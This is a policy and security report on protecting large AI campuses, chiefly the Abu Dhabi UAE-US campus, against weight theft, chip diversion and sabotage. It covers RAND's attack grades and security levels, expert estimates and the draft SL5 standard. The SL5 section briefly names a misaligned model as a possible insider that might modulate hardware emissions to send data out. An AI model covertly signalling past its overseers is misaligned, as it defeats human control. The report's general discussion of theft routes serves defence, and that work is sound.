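# Securing large international AI campuses against the theft of model weights and chips

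## What an AI campus holds and what can be stolen from it

An AI campus is a site, or a linked group of sites, that holds data centres built for artificial intelligence and the research buildings attached to them. Governments and companies are planning several very large ones outside the United States, mostly to run American chips and American models. These campuses create a security problem because rival states and criminals want both the models and the chips and have trouble getting either. The largest of these planned campuses is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, with a capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). At full size, it could use a quarter as much power as the whole United Arab Emirates uses now (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

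### Weights, accelerators and the buildings around them

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model performs well, which for an advanced model can cost billions of dollars in chip time, data and salaries. The resulting file is only a few terabytes, according to an estimate in *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025). Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable software and hardware can run the model without understanding how its developers made it.

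The hardware is mostly accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for AI computation. The best known are the data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) made by the American company Nvidia. Large operators buy them by the rack, a steel cabinet somewhat taller than a person. One current model, the GB300 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs in 18 flat drawers called compute trays. Another nine trays hold switches that connect the GPUs into a single machine. Lenovo, which sells a version, puts the power draw at 135 kilowatts, with peaks up to 155.

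Racks stand in data halls, near the storage servers that hold the weights when no machine is using them. To run a model, an operator copies its weights from storage into GPU memory, often through drives inside the trays, so a working site holds several copies of the same file at once. Staff in control rooms monitor the power, the cooling and the state of the machines, and often the doors and cameras. They can also administer a tray remotely through a small separate computer built into it.

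Power and cooling equipment takes up much of the rest of the site. Water carries away about 90% of the heat from a GB300 rack, so a failed pump can stop a hall about as surely as a failed substation. Fibre-optic cables link the halls to each other and to customers abroad. The site also has offices and, on some campuses, a science park, where researchers, companies and visitors work.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

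The US and UAE presidents attended the unveiling of the plan on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would cover 10 square miles (26 square kilometres), run on nuclear, solar and gas power, and include a science park. Nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, close enough for a fast connection. The Emirati company G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. The two governments reserved the computing capacity for American hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud services, such as Microsoft and Google) and for cloud providers they approve. The UAE also promised strict measures to prevent diversion of the technology.

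Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Microsoft has invested $1.5 billion in the company and has a seat on its board. G42's subsidiary Khazna builds and runs data centres, and another subsidiary, Core42, rents out computing.

The first phase, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, should cost $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

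The number of chips the campus may receive has changed over time. In May 2025, two unnamed sources told Reuters about a draft agreement that would have let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027 and perhaps until 2030 (Malay Mail, 2025). G42 would get 100,000 of them a year, and American companies building in the UAE would share the rest. The sources warned that the terms could still change. The number seems realistic for the size of the campus. At 72 chips to a rack, 500,000 chips fill about 6,900 racks, and at 135 kilowatts each those racks draw about 940 megawatts (MW). One year's quota would use nearly a fifth of the campus's power capacity, and five or six years' worth would use all of it.

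The first approval was much smaller. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department cleared G42 in November 2025 to buy computing power equal to 35,000 GB300 chips. In July 2026 the department replaced case-by-case approval with a list of approved recipients. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, in the Federal Register (2026), allows UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. For G42 and Core42 this permission lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the department decides otherwise. The 2025 quota, which the governments never published as a final term, is therefore no longer a good guide to how many chips will arrive.

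The buildings for the first 200 MW look close to finished. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington said that a first batch of chips had reached the country, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Three months later, in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026), Khazna's chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, described two enclosed buildings of 100 MW each, with equipment on the roofs and installation under way inside. He expected to hand capacity over to customers before the end of the year. These accounts all come from people with an interest in reporting progress, and by early December there seems to have been no announcement that the capacity was running. The four gigawatts beyond Stargate UAE are still only planned, and officials have been revising the plan since the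 Iranian attacks of 2026.

Abu Dhabi is one of several cases. Al Bayan's *«سينتكس» تخطط لمجمع ذكاء اصطناعي بسعة 200 ميجاواط في العين* describes an Emirati developer's plan for a 200 MW campus at Al Ain airport. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) reports that the US government has approved 300,000 advanced chips for data centres in Qatar.

### Four kinds of loss

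"Theft" or "leakage" from an AI campus can refer to at least four different losses, and a measure that works well against one may do nothing against another.

Weight theft is copying model weights without the owner's permission, over a network or on physical media. How much an attacker has to carry is a matter of multiplication. Take a model with a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number:

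10¹² weights × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes.

Portable drives of that size are ordinary consumer goods, and the drives inside the machines hold more. Lenovo's standard configuration puts four in every compute tray. Each drive is 9.5 millimetres thick and holds 3.84 terabytes, enough for the whole model. A trillion weights is a round number for illustration. A model ten times as large would need 20 terabytes, or six such drives. But engineers often store weights at lower precision, and at 4 bits each the trillion-weight model takes up only half a terabyte.

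The thief also does not need a campus to run the stolen model. According to Nvidia, a single one of its GB300 racks has 20 terabytes of GPU memory, ten times what the 2-terabyte model occupies. Serving millions of customers takes many racks, but a state that wants the model for its own intelligence service or weapons laboratory would need far fewer.

Weight theft is hard to detect because the thief takes a copy and the original keeps running. The owner can learn of the theft only from traces, such as an odd log entry or an unexplained flow of data, and a careful thief will try to leave none. Discovering the theft does not help much, because the owner cannot change the weights in a copy on another country's servers the way they could change a stolen password. Nor can anyone find out how many further copies exist. The stolen weights lose value only as newer models overtake them.

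Chip diversion means moving accelerators to a user or country that export rules do not allow. The size of the hardware makes this harder. The GB200 rack, the direct predecessor of the GB300, weighs 1.36 tonnes, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*. Thieves would have to disconnect the rack from its coolant pipes and power supply, wheel it out of the hall and load it onto a lorry, and its 72 GPUs would drop off the network. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, concluded in 2025 that diversion is easy to prevent, because an official need only visit and "count the server racks to make sure the chips are still there". Patel and colleagues, who quote him, also think large-scale diversion from the UAE is unlikely, since American companies or firms closely tied to them will run most of the machines. They add that anyone who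 has a chip in hand can easily fool software that reports its location, so physical inspection remains necessary.

Counting racks is a coarser check than Sacks made it sound, because a thief could take a compute tray and leave the rack in place. The tray is the part worth stealing. It holds four GPUs and weighs 29 kilograms, and although Lenovo recommends a lift for handling trays, two people could carry one to a van. Such a site would also normally have spare trays in a storeroom. Lenovo advises customers who want repairs by the next business day to keep spares equal to 2% of their order. If the racks used all of the first 200 MW, there would be about 1,500 of them, with some 27,000 compute trays, and a 2% reserve would be more than 500 trays. Cooling takes part of the power, so the true numbers would be somewhat lower. To find out whether chips are missing, an inspector has to check serial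 numbers in both the halls and the storeroom and compare them with what the exporter shipped. The comparison with shipments is needed because chips can also go missing before they reach the campus. The Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE partly because smugglers might exploit the country's excellent transport links.

A company barred from buying the chips can use them remotely by renting them over a network, usually under another name. An inspector who counts the racks won't detect this, because none are missing. The defence is to establish who the customer really is, through what banks call know-your-customer checks. Patel and colleagues support strict checks above some threshold of rented computing power, but concede that determined buyers get past them. As an example from chip manufacturing, they write that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the processor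 dies for the AI chips of China's Huawei because a company called Sophgo placed the orders and TSMC did not see who was behind it.

Unlike weight theft, this loss stops when the operator closes the account. But the renter keeps whatever they have already computed, which may include a newly trained model. A lawful customer who trains a model on rented chips is also entitled to take the weights off the campus. A transfer of several terabytes out of the campus can therefore be a crime or an ordinary delivery, and to tell which, the operator has to know which customer owns which file.

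Saboteurs do damage without stealing anything. They destroy or disable machines, cut off their power or cooling, delete weights, or alter the weights so that the model misbehaves. Some of their targets are outside the campus. In Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026), Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, listed substations, cable routes, undersea links and every vendor with remote access among the things to protect. Defending against sabotage can also make theft easier. Keeping spare copies of the weights at a second site is a sensible precaution against a fire or a missile, but it gives a thief a second place to try.

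### What a science park adds

A data centre on its own needs few people. Khazna's operations team has a little over 230 specialists for more than 30 data centres, or seven or eight per site. Guards, contractors and customers' technicians add to that number, but few people have a reason to enter a data hall. An operator can vet all of them and treat anyone else as an intruder.

A science park cannot work that way, because it exists to bring people together, and a large share of them will be new each year. Start-ups and research institutes lease floors and run their own computers to their own standards. Students stay for a few terms, and visitors come for a conference or a morning's meeting. All of them expect wireless internet, and unless the builders separate the networks, the one that serves the seminar rooms may share cables or administrators with the one that controls the doors and cooling.

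The published plans for Abu Dhabi say almost nothing about who will occupy the science park there. The project at Al Ain gives a better idea of how close tenants may be to the data halls. Its developer has set aside part of the capacity for services to government bodies, companies and local AI laboratories, and the laboratories are to work from office buildings inside the complex. About 100 MW would go to hyperscalers and government clients as the main tenants. The data halls would be underground and fortified, which is a good defence against some attackers but not against a tenant with a pass.

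Research habits matter as much as the buildings do. Scientists publish, share code, invite colleagues and change employers, which is a large part of why science works. In Gulf News' *Pioneering AI*, a fellow at Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence says he plans to spend time at Oxford and bring what he learns back to the region. Nobody should find this suspicious. Any science park in Abu Dhabi would want people like him, and a security officer who treated each such trip as a possible leak would soon drive them away.

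A cloud customer sends questions to a model and gets answers without needing access to the weights. Some researchers do need access, because they study how a model works inside or retrain it for Arabic or for medicine. A science park therefore brings the outsiders with the best legitimate reasons to ask for a copy of the weights near the data halls. Refusing them all would defeat much of the purpose of putting a park on the campus, but each project the owner approves increases the number of people who could take the weights.

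### Who wants what protected

The company that developed a model cares most about the weights and wants nobody to be able to read them, including the landlord, the data centre's staff and the host government. A company that has bought chips to rent out worries first about outages, because its money is in the hardware, which earns nothing while idle.

The host state regards the campus as national infrastructure. Al Kuwaiti said that operators must secure data centres as "sovereign assets from the first design drawing". He wants the UAE to be the world's most trusted digital hub, and a prolonged failure would damage that ambition as badly as a theft. Host governments also care about the exposure of their own citizens' data, which barely figures in the American debate. For the UAE, the foreign party with access to that data may well be an American company. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive,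 speaks of medical records and public services, and of people's right to know where such data is and who can access it.

The exporting state worries about where its technology ends up. Washington would regard a thousand chips reaching China as a policy failure, and so as more serious than the nuisance of an outage in Abu Dhabi. In November 2026 the UAE, Qatar, Britain, Japan and others joined the United States in the San Francisco Declaration. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports that it covers technologies whose theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Some American critics doubt that the host's loyalty is enough to keep the technology safe. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out in Hindustan Times'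 *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* that helping in a war does not prove that a country can keep a data centre secure.

The parties can all agree to oppose theft, but they are likelier to disagree over particular devices and points of access. One example is software that reports each chip's location and configuration to Nvidia, which would pass the data to the American government. Washington sees this software as a safeguard, while a host that counts every vendor's remote connection as a weak point sees it as foreign access to a sovereign asset. Ownership raises a harder question, because the man who controls the company that builds and helps to run the Abu Dhabi campus is also responsible for the host's national security. An American developer that places its weights there has to decide whether to treat the host state only as a guard or also as a possible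 intruder, which would require a much more expensive building.

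## Expert judgements of who could attack and how

There is no public record of break-ins at AI campuses, so a developer deciding how to protect its weights in Abu Dhabi has to rely on what security experts believe attackers can do. The fullest collection of these beliefs is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, a non-profit research organisation in California. Its terms are now widely used, and in December 2026 newspapers used RAND's numbers to report how well OpenAI and Anthropic protect their models.

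### How RAND built its scale

Sella Nevo's team at RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at one. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

The RAND team then listed 38 ways an attacker could get at weights, which it called attack vectors, and grouped them into nine categories. It included a vector if it found evidence of real-world use. Without such evidence, it included a vector if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several testified that attackers already used it in secret. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. The other five are attacks specific to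 AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted employees.

RAND grades attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It calls the grades operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5.

| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
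|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

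An insider counts as OC3 even with no budget, because they already have access that a criminal group would have to gain. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that only a handful of operations reach OC5. A campus therefore faces an OC5 operation only if it holds one of the few things a major power wants most, which may well include a leading developer's newest weights.

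RAND defines each security level by the attacker a system can stop. An SL3 system can probably stop OC3, but RAND worded SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. Each level also has a benchmark, a list of measures that RAND regards as the minimum. At SL2, weights stay on servers, guards control entry to the data centre and visitors use a separate network. At SL3, the organisation runs an insider-threat programme, gives few people access to the weights and makes them work through software that hinders copying. At SL4, it isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

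RAND offered the lists as guidelines, not requirements. Its *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) is closer to a checklist. It breaks SL3 into 262 controls, adapted from a US government catalogue, that a company could introduce in six to twelve months.

### Three ways in

RAND asked the experts how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each vector. It reports the answers on a scale from 1 to 5, in steps of 20 percentage points, so that 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 3 means 40–60% and 5 means more than 80%. These are RAND's scores for five of the 38 vectors:

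| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising services or equipment the target uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Exposed credentials are passwords or keys left where an attacker can find them. Even an amateur has about a 50% chance of succeeding this way. Better-funded attackers can search more thoroughly, but the scores rise slowly with funding because the defender has already made the mistake.

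Supply-chain compromise needs more preparation. The attacker tampers with a product or service before the target starts using it, or gets in through the supplier afterwards. An amateur has little chance, but a criminal syndicate already scores 4. A campus buys switches, cameras, pumps and building software from dozens of firms. RAND expects an organisation at SL3 to monitor all its suppliers, including those that provide its air conditioning.

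Direct physical access becomes feasible at OC3, probably because RAND scored each grade by its most capable member and OC3 includes employees, who may only have to walk in. Getting in is much harder for outsiders, as the scores for evading access controls show. A syndicate gets the lowest score, and a state running a top-priority operation gets the highest.

Nine vectors in the table score 1 for all three lower grades and higher for at least one of the state grades, although RAND counts eight in its text. Four of the nine are physical, and two more involve planting an employee or putting pressure on the organisation. Much of a state's advantage over a criminal gang is therefore its ability to send people. A company that hires only network engineers to protect a campus will leave many of these vectors uncovered.

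The scores are easy to misread because RAND counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps might remain. RAND also assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 security, apart from any specific defence that the vector had to overcome. If a theft takes three steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the whole attempt succeeds 34% of the time (0.7³). Repeated attempts improve the attacker's chances. If each attempt has a 10% chance, at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a defence that stops one can also stop the next, but a state that can run a hundred operations a year can tolerate many failures.

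RAND also mostly assumed that the thief was a foreign state acting in secret. It warned that companies will find it much harder to prevent theft in countries whose intelligence services use state power against targets on their own soil. The scores are therefore too low for a developer in Abu Dhabi that treats the host government as a possible intruder, because that government may not need to evade the access controls if it can order the guards to open the door.

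In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, draw on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and single out three ways of attacking data centres that defenders neglect. The first is a side-channel attack, in which someone measures a machine's electromagnetic or power emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich think today's AI chips are probably poorly defended against this, and secret chip designs make it hard for independent researchers to check. The second is tampering with cables, cooling or power equipment before anyone installs it. In the third, an attacker who is already inside sends the weights out through the main network, a covert channel or the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines.

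The problem is neglected partly because responsibility is spread across many vendors. At a site like the one in Abu Dhabi, the chip maker, the server maker, the builder, the cloud operator and the model's developer each control part of the defence, and each can assume that another has dealt with the problem. According to the IAPS paper, data centres outside the West will probably be especially vulnerable, and security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to retrofit. This is an argument for settling these questions while four-fifths of the Abu Dhabi campus is still only planned.

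### Why ideas leak more easily than weights

The researchers on a campus also know things worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's method to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are valuable because they reduce the number of chips needed. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a language model of a given quality halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. A thief who obtained a year's worth of insights could in principle train the same model with about a third of the computing power, which would help a country that cannot buy enough chips. Unlike stolen weights, which provide one model, a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided they have the chips and engineers to use it.

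For security, the main difference between model weights and insights is size. At one byte per character and 3,000 characters per page, the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example would fill about 670 million pages. Nobody can memorise that, recite it over the phone or photograph it from a screen. The thief needs a drive or a fast connection, and the defender can look for either. An insight, however, may fit on a single page. Participants in the RAND study thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which modern language models depend, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

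For this study RAND consulted 20 experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The resulting list has 44 vectors in the same nine categories. Most come from the earlier report, and six are new:

- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- drawing people out in conversation
- former employees
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later gives secrets away

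The experts worried most about human intelligence gathering, including from staff who unintentionally say too much. They also judged several attack vectors feasible even for amateurs, because these depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the same five grades of attacker. ISL2 is mostly good practice, such as sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At ISL3, the organisation divides its secrets into formal compartments and bans personal devices from AI research. ISL4 bans wireless internet in secure areas and requires rooms shielded against radio emissions, reviews of publications and strict rules on foreign travel. ISL5 adds on-site living quarters and, for the most sensitive work, complete network isolation and a ban on remote work.

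A science park that adopted ISL4 throughout would lose most of the people it was built for. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow an organisation to choose different levels for different assets, for instance the fourth level for its weights and the second for its insights. That combination suits a campus, because the data halls can be closed and heavily guarded while the park stays fairly open, as long as a developer does its most secret research elsewhere. A developer that moves that research into the park to be near the chips should assume that some of it will leak.

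### Where the leading companies stand

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below. Its sources were two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

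The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which acknowledged in an August risk report that its security could not counter sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). A company has little reason to invent such a weakness. Anthropic also made the more self-serving claim that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* reports that an Anthropic spokesman has since said the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

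Earlier estimates were similar or a little lower. In her May talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025) put most leading developers between SL2 and SL3, with some much lower and perhaps a few starting on SL4. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, but stressed that the estimate was her own. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the companies broadly at SL3 and credits Anthropic with some progress towards SL4. For example, Anthropic limits how much data can leave its network, but it does this at the network level, while SL4 calls for a limit in hardware.

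These judges differ by about one level, and none of them puts any company at SL4 overall. Nevo says in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the top operations of the most capable states.

Outside reviews of companies' security plans were no more reassuring. Nevo found that Google DeepMind intended only SL2 for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review of several developers' policies, says that only Anthropic aims to protect weights against states, and that this promise is hard to believe without a more detailed plan. The companies may have revised these policies since.

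All these ratings are of companies, and a company's rating does not carry over to a campus that someone else operates. One of RAND's 38 attack vectors is finding an additional, less secure copy of sensitive data. An amateur scores 2 on this vector, and a state agency running a standard operation scores 5. If Anthropic or OpenAI reached SL4 at home but sent its weights to an SL2 building in the Gulf, a sensible thief would target the Gulf building.

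### When AI does the hackers' work

RAND defined its attackers by how many skilled people they have and how long those people can work. AI models that find and exploit software flaws can replace some of that labour, so a weak attacker may now be able to do what RAND expected only of a stronger one.

The effect should be largest for zero-days, flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about. In RAND's table, finding and exploiting a zero-day scores 1 for an amateur, 2 for a lone professional and 4 for a syndicate. Thiergart said in her talk that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the core of the Linux operating system. A year later, in *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US congressional committee that the leading models could find new flaws on their own, and that criminals with little skill were already making money from AI-generated ransomware.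 If a model makes a lone professional as good at this task as RAND's ten-person syndicate, the professional's chance of success rises from 20–40% to 60–80%, with no change in staff or budget.

RAND knew that some of its scores would age quickly, and marked seven attack vectors that could change very fast, including tricking people, cracking passwords and the attacks specific to AI. It did not mark the vectors for zero-days. There seems to be no published revision of the 2024 table that accounts for current models.

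Experts disagree about how sudden the change has been. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. Chris Meserole argues that the newest models continue a long-standing trend. He cites researchers who predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a test of software engineering would reach 87% a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos then reached 93%. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, which the large AI developers support, so he has an interest in making their products look unsurprising. But the prediction was made before the results were known, and it seems fair evidence for his view. The 2024 scores are equally outdated whether the rise over the two years since was steady or sudden.

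AI helps much less with attacks that depend on sending people. An amateur with an excellent model still cannot intercept a national phone network, get an agent hired or bring armed men to a gate. The gap between a lone hacker and a state is therefore closing faster for cyberattacks than for physical attacks.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, and Meserole considers this one of the best responses available. Nevo expects defenders to be slower than attackers, because a defender has to test a fix, get it approved and install it everywhere, while an attacker needs only one machine that still has the flaw. Meserole also expects AI to hurt small, thinly defended operators most, and names water and energy among the sectors at risk. A campus that buys its power and water from outside will be exposed to those weaknesses however secure its own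 network is.

A company that completed RAND's SL3 list in 2024 and has changed nothing since would still meet the SL3 benchmark. It may no longer meet the definition, though, because the criminals SL3 is supposed to stop have become more capable.

### How far to trust the estimates

The studies agree with one another partly because some of the same people worked on them. Nevo led the 2024 report, co-wrote the report on insights and wrote the proposal for an SL5 programme. Brass-Gershovich is first author of the report on insights and co-wrote the IAPS study. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who told the Financial Times that the labs should have to do more, is among the experts whom RAND thanked in 2024. This overlap is not improper in such a small field, but the 32, 20 and 21 experts should not be counted as 73 independent opinions, and the later RAND study started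 from the vectors and grades of the earlier one.

RAND's method of collecting scores may also have produced some agreement. After the first round, the team showed experts its tentative estimates and asked for corrections, and people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are not mathematical averages. RAND discloses all of this and describes each score as a rough centre of opinion.

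The experts largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 can do and much less about OC4 and OC5, the most capable attackers. They also agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. A campus abroad has to worry about states, and about physical and human attacks in particular, and the experts' estimates are least certain for these threats.

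Better data would settle some of this, but few successful state operations become public. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never come to light. RAND plausibly concludes that its scores may be too low, but secrecy also makes exaggeration hard to detect. In the study on insights, some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential. Outsiders cannot tell whether the intelligence veterans know of cases the others have never heard about or are used to employers for whom cost mattered less.

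Security levels are also judged rather than measured. An assessor compares a company with the list, decides whether its departures from the list matter, and estimates whether a certain kind of attacker would get in. Competent assessors can disagree, and RAND itself calls the task "challenging and even controversial". The method is probably too imprecise to settle whether OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or just below it. An SL4 requirement in an export licence would mean little unless the government also specified who decides whether a company meets it, and on what evidence.

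The best reply to these criticisms is that nobody has a better basis for planning against the strongest attackers. Insurers estimate the risk of fire by counting past fires, but there is no public count of OC5 operations, and no company can hire a thousand people for several years to test its defences. Some analysts instead use the price of an attack, such as $500,000 for a way into a popular web browser. RAND points out that this price is misleading for states, which have already paid for their tools and can reuse them at little extra cost. Explicit scores at least let critics challenge specific estimates, for example by arguing that a syndicate's chance of compromising a supplier is below 60%.

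That reply seems right for decisions that cannot wait. The ranking of attackers and the list of vectors are more reliable than the individual percentages, and they are enough to decide which security measures a building should leave room for. Nevo would keep SL5 possible without requiring it yet, starting with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. Full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The same approach makes sense in Abu Dhabi, where the operator can tighten its rules on visitors in an afternoon but would need years to move a data hall away from the offices next to it.

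## Design standards for buildings, networks and machines

A security level defines how strong an attacker a site should withstand, but builders also need to know which walls must be continuous, which cables may leave a room and which operations the chips must block. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public requirements for the top level. It is version 0.1 of a standard from the SL5 Task Force, whose technical side has grown to about 100 people from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head, though neither has necessarily endorsed the whole standard.

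The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip features. Even this schedule may be too slow. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, on the present course SL5 will probably arrive only after AI has begun to automate AI research.

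The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay keeps the catalogue's text and fills in its blanks. For example, the catalogue calls for two-door entry lobbies at locations the organisation chooses, and the draft specifies every entrance and exit of the protected area.

The assumed attacker is RAND's OC5, a state operation with a thousand people, a billion dollars and expertise years ahead of public knowledge. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that is close to automating its own research. They expect such a company to earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it, so their network has no customers on it. They want to protect research code, "covered models" (those the company decides need SL5) and the models' input and output data. They also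 count a misaligned model as a possible insider, but leave specific defences against it to a later version.

### The site and the building

The building rules come from ICD 705, a US intelligence directive on rooms where staff handle some of the most sensitive classified material. The draft divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Everything with a network path to protected information is in a Red Zone, including the desks where researchers log in. A Black Zone has no such path, though it may share a building with a Red Zone. Fences, guarded lobbies and other controlled areas surround the Red Zone, giving guards several chances to notice intruders before they reach its wall.

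The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form one continuous shell, so that a thief can't get round a locked door through a false ceiling or raised floor. Pipes, ducts and power lines must cross the shell without leaving a gap. This is harder in an AI data hall than in an office, because liquid-cooled racks need wide coolant pipes and heavy power feeds. The draft bans windows unless a safety code requires them, and the walls must muffle speech.

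People enter and leave through a mantrap, a lobby with two interlocking doors. Between the doors they prove their identity in more than one way while sensors check that nobody has followed them in. A mantrap prevents tailgating and the use of borrowed passes, but it does not detect a 9.5-millimetre drive hidden in a jacket pocket.

Sensors cover every entry point and detect movement inside. Guards have 5 minutes to respond to an alarm where protected material lies in the open, and 15 minutes where staff lock it in approved containers before leaving. A running rack cannot be locked in such a container, so the 5-minute limit probably applies to a data hall, and it is hard to meet on a large campus. The Abu Dhabi campus would cover 26 square kilometres. If it were square, its corners would be 3.6 kilometres from a guardhouse at the centre. A car averaging 50 kilometres an hour would take more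 than four minutes to reach them, leaving guards less than a minute to get inside a building. Such a site would need several guard posts close to the halls.

Electronic equipment leaks faint radio signals and disturbs its own power supply, and a skilled listener can recover information from both. The countermeasures, which the US government calls TEMPEST, are metal shielding around the zone and equipment that smooths the power line. The draft also bans wireless devices, microphones and video calls inside Red Zones. The racks that process covered models need a second layer of shielding, an enclosure that weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. One reason the task force gives for this enclosure is that an advanced model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send a message out. The task force has not decided whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

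An owner concerned only about the theft of weights can apply fewer of the ICD 705 rules than one also concerned about sabotage or the loss of research ideas. The soundproofing rules, for example, could probably be dropped, because two terabytes of weights are too much data to leak through speech. The choice affects cost, and the owner has to make it before construction starts.

### The network

The SL5 Network has no connection to the internet or to any other outside network. It contains the Weight Enclaves, smaller isolated networks for the machines that read the weights directly. These machines are used to train, run or adjust a model, or to study its inner workings.

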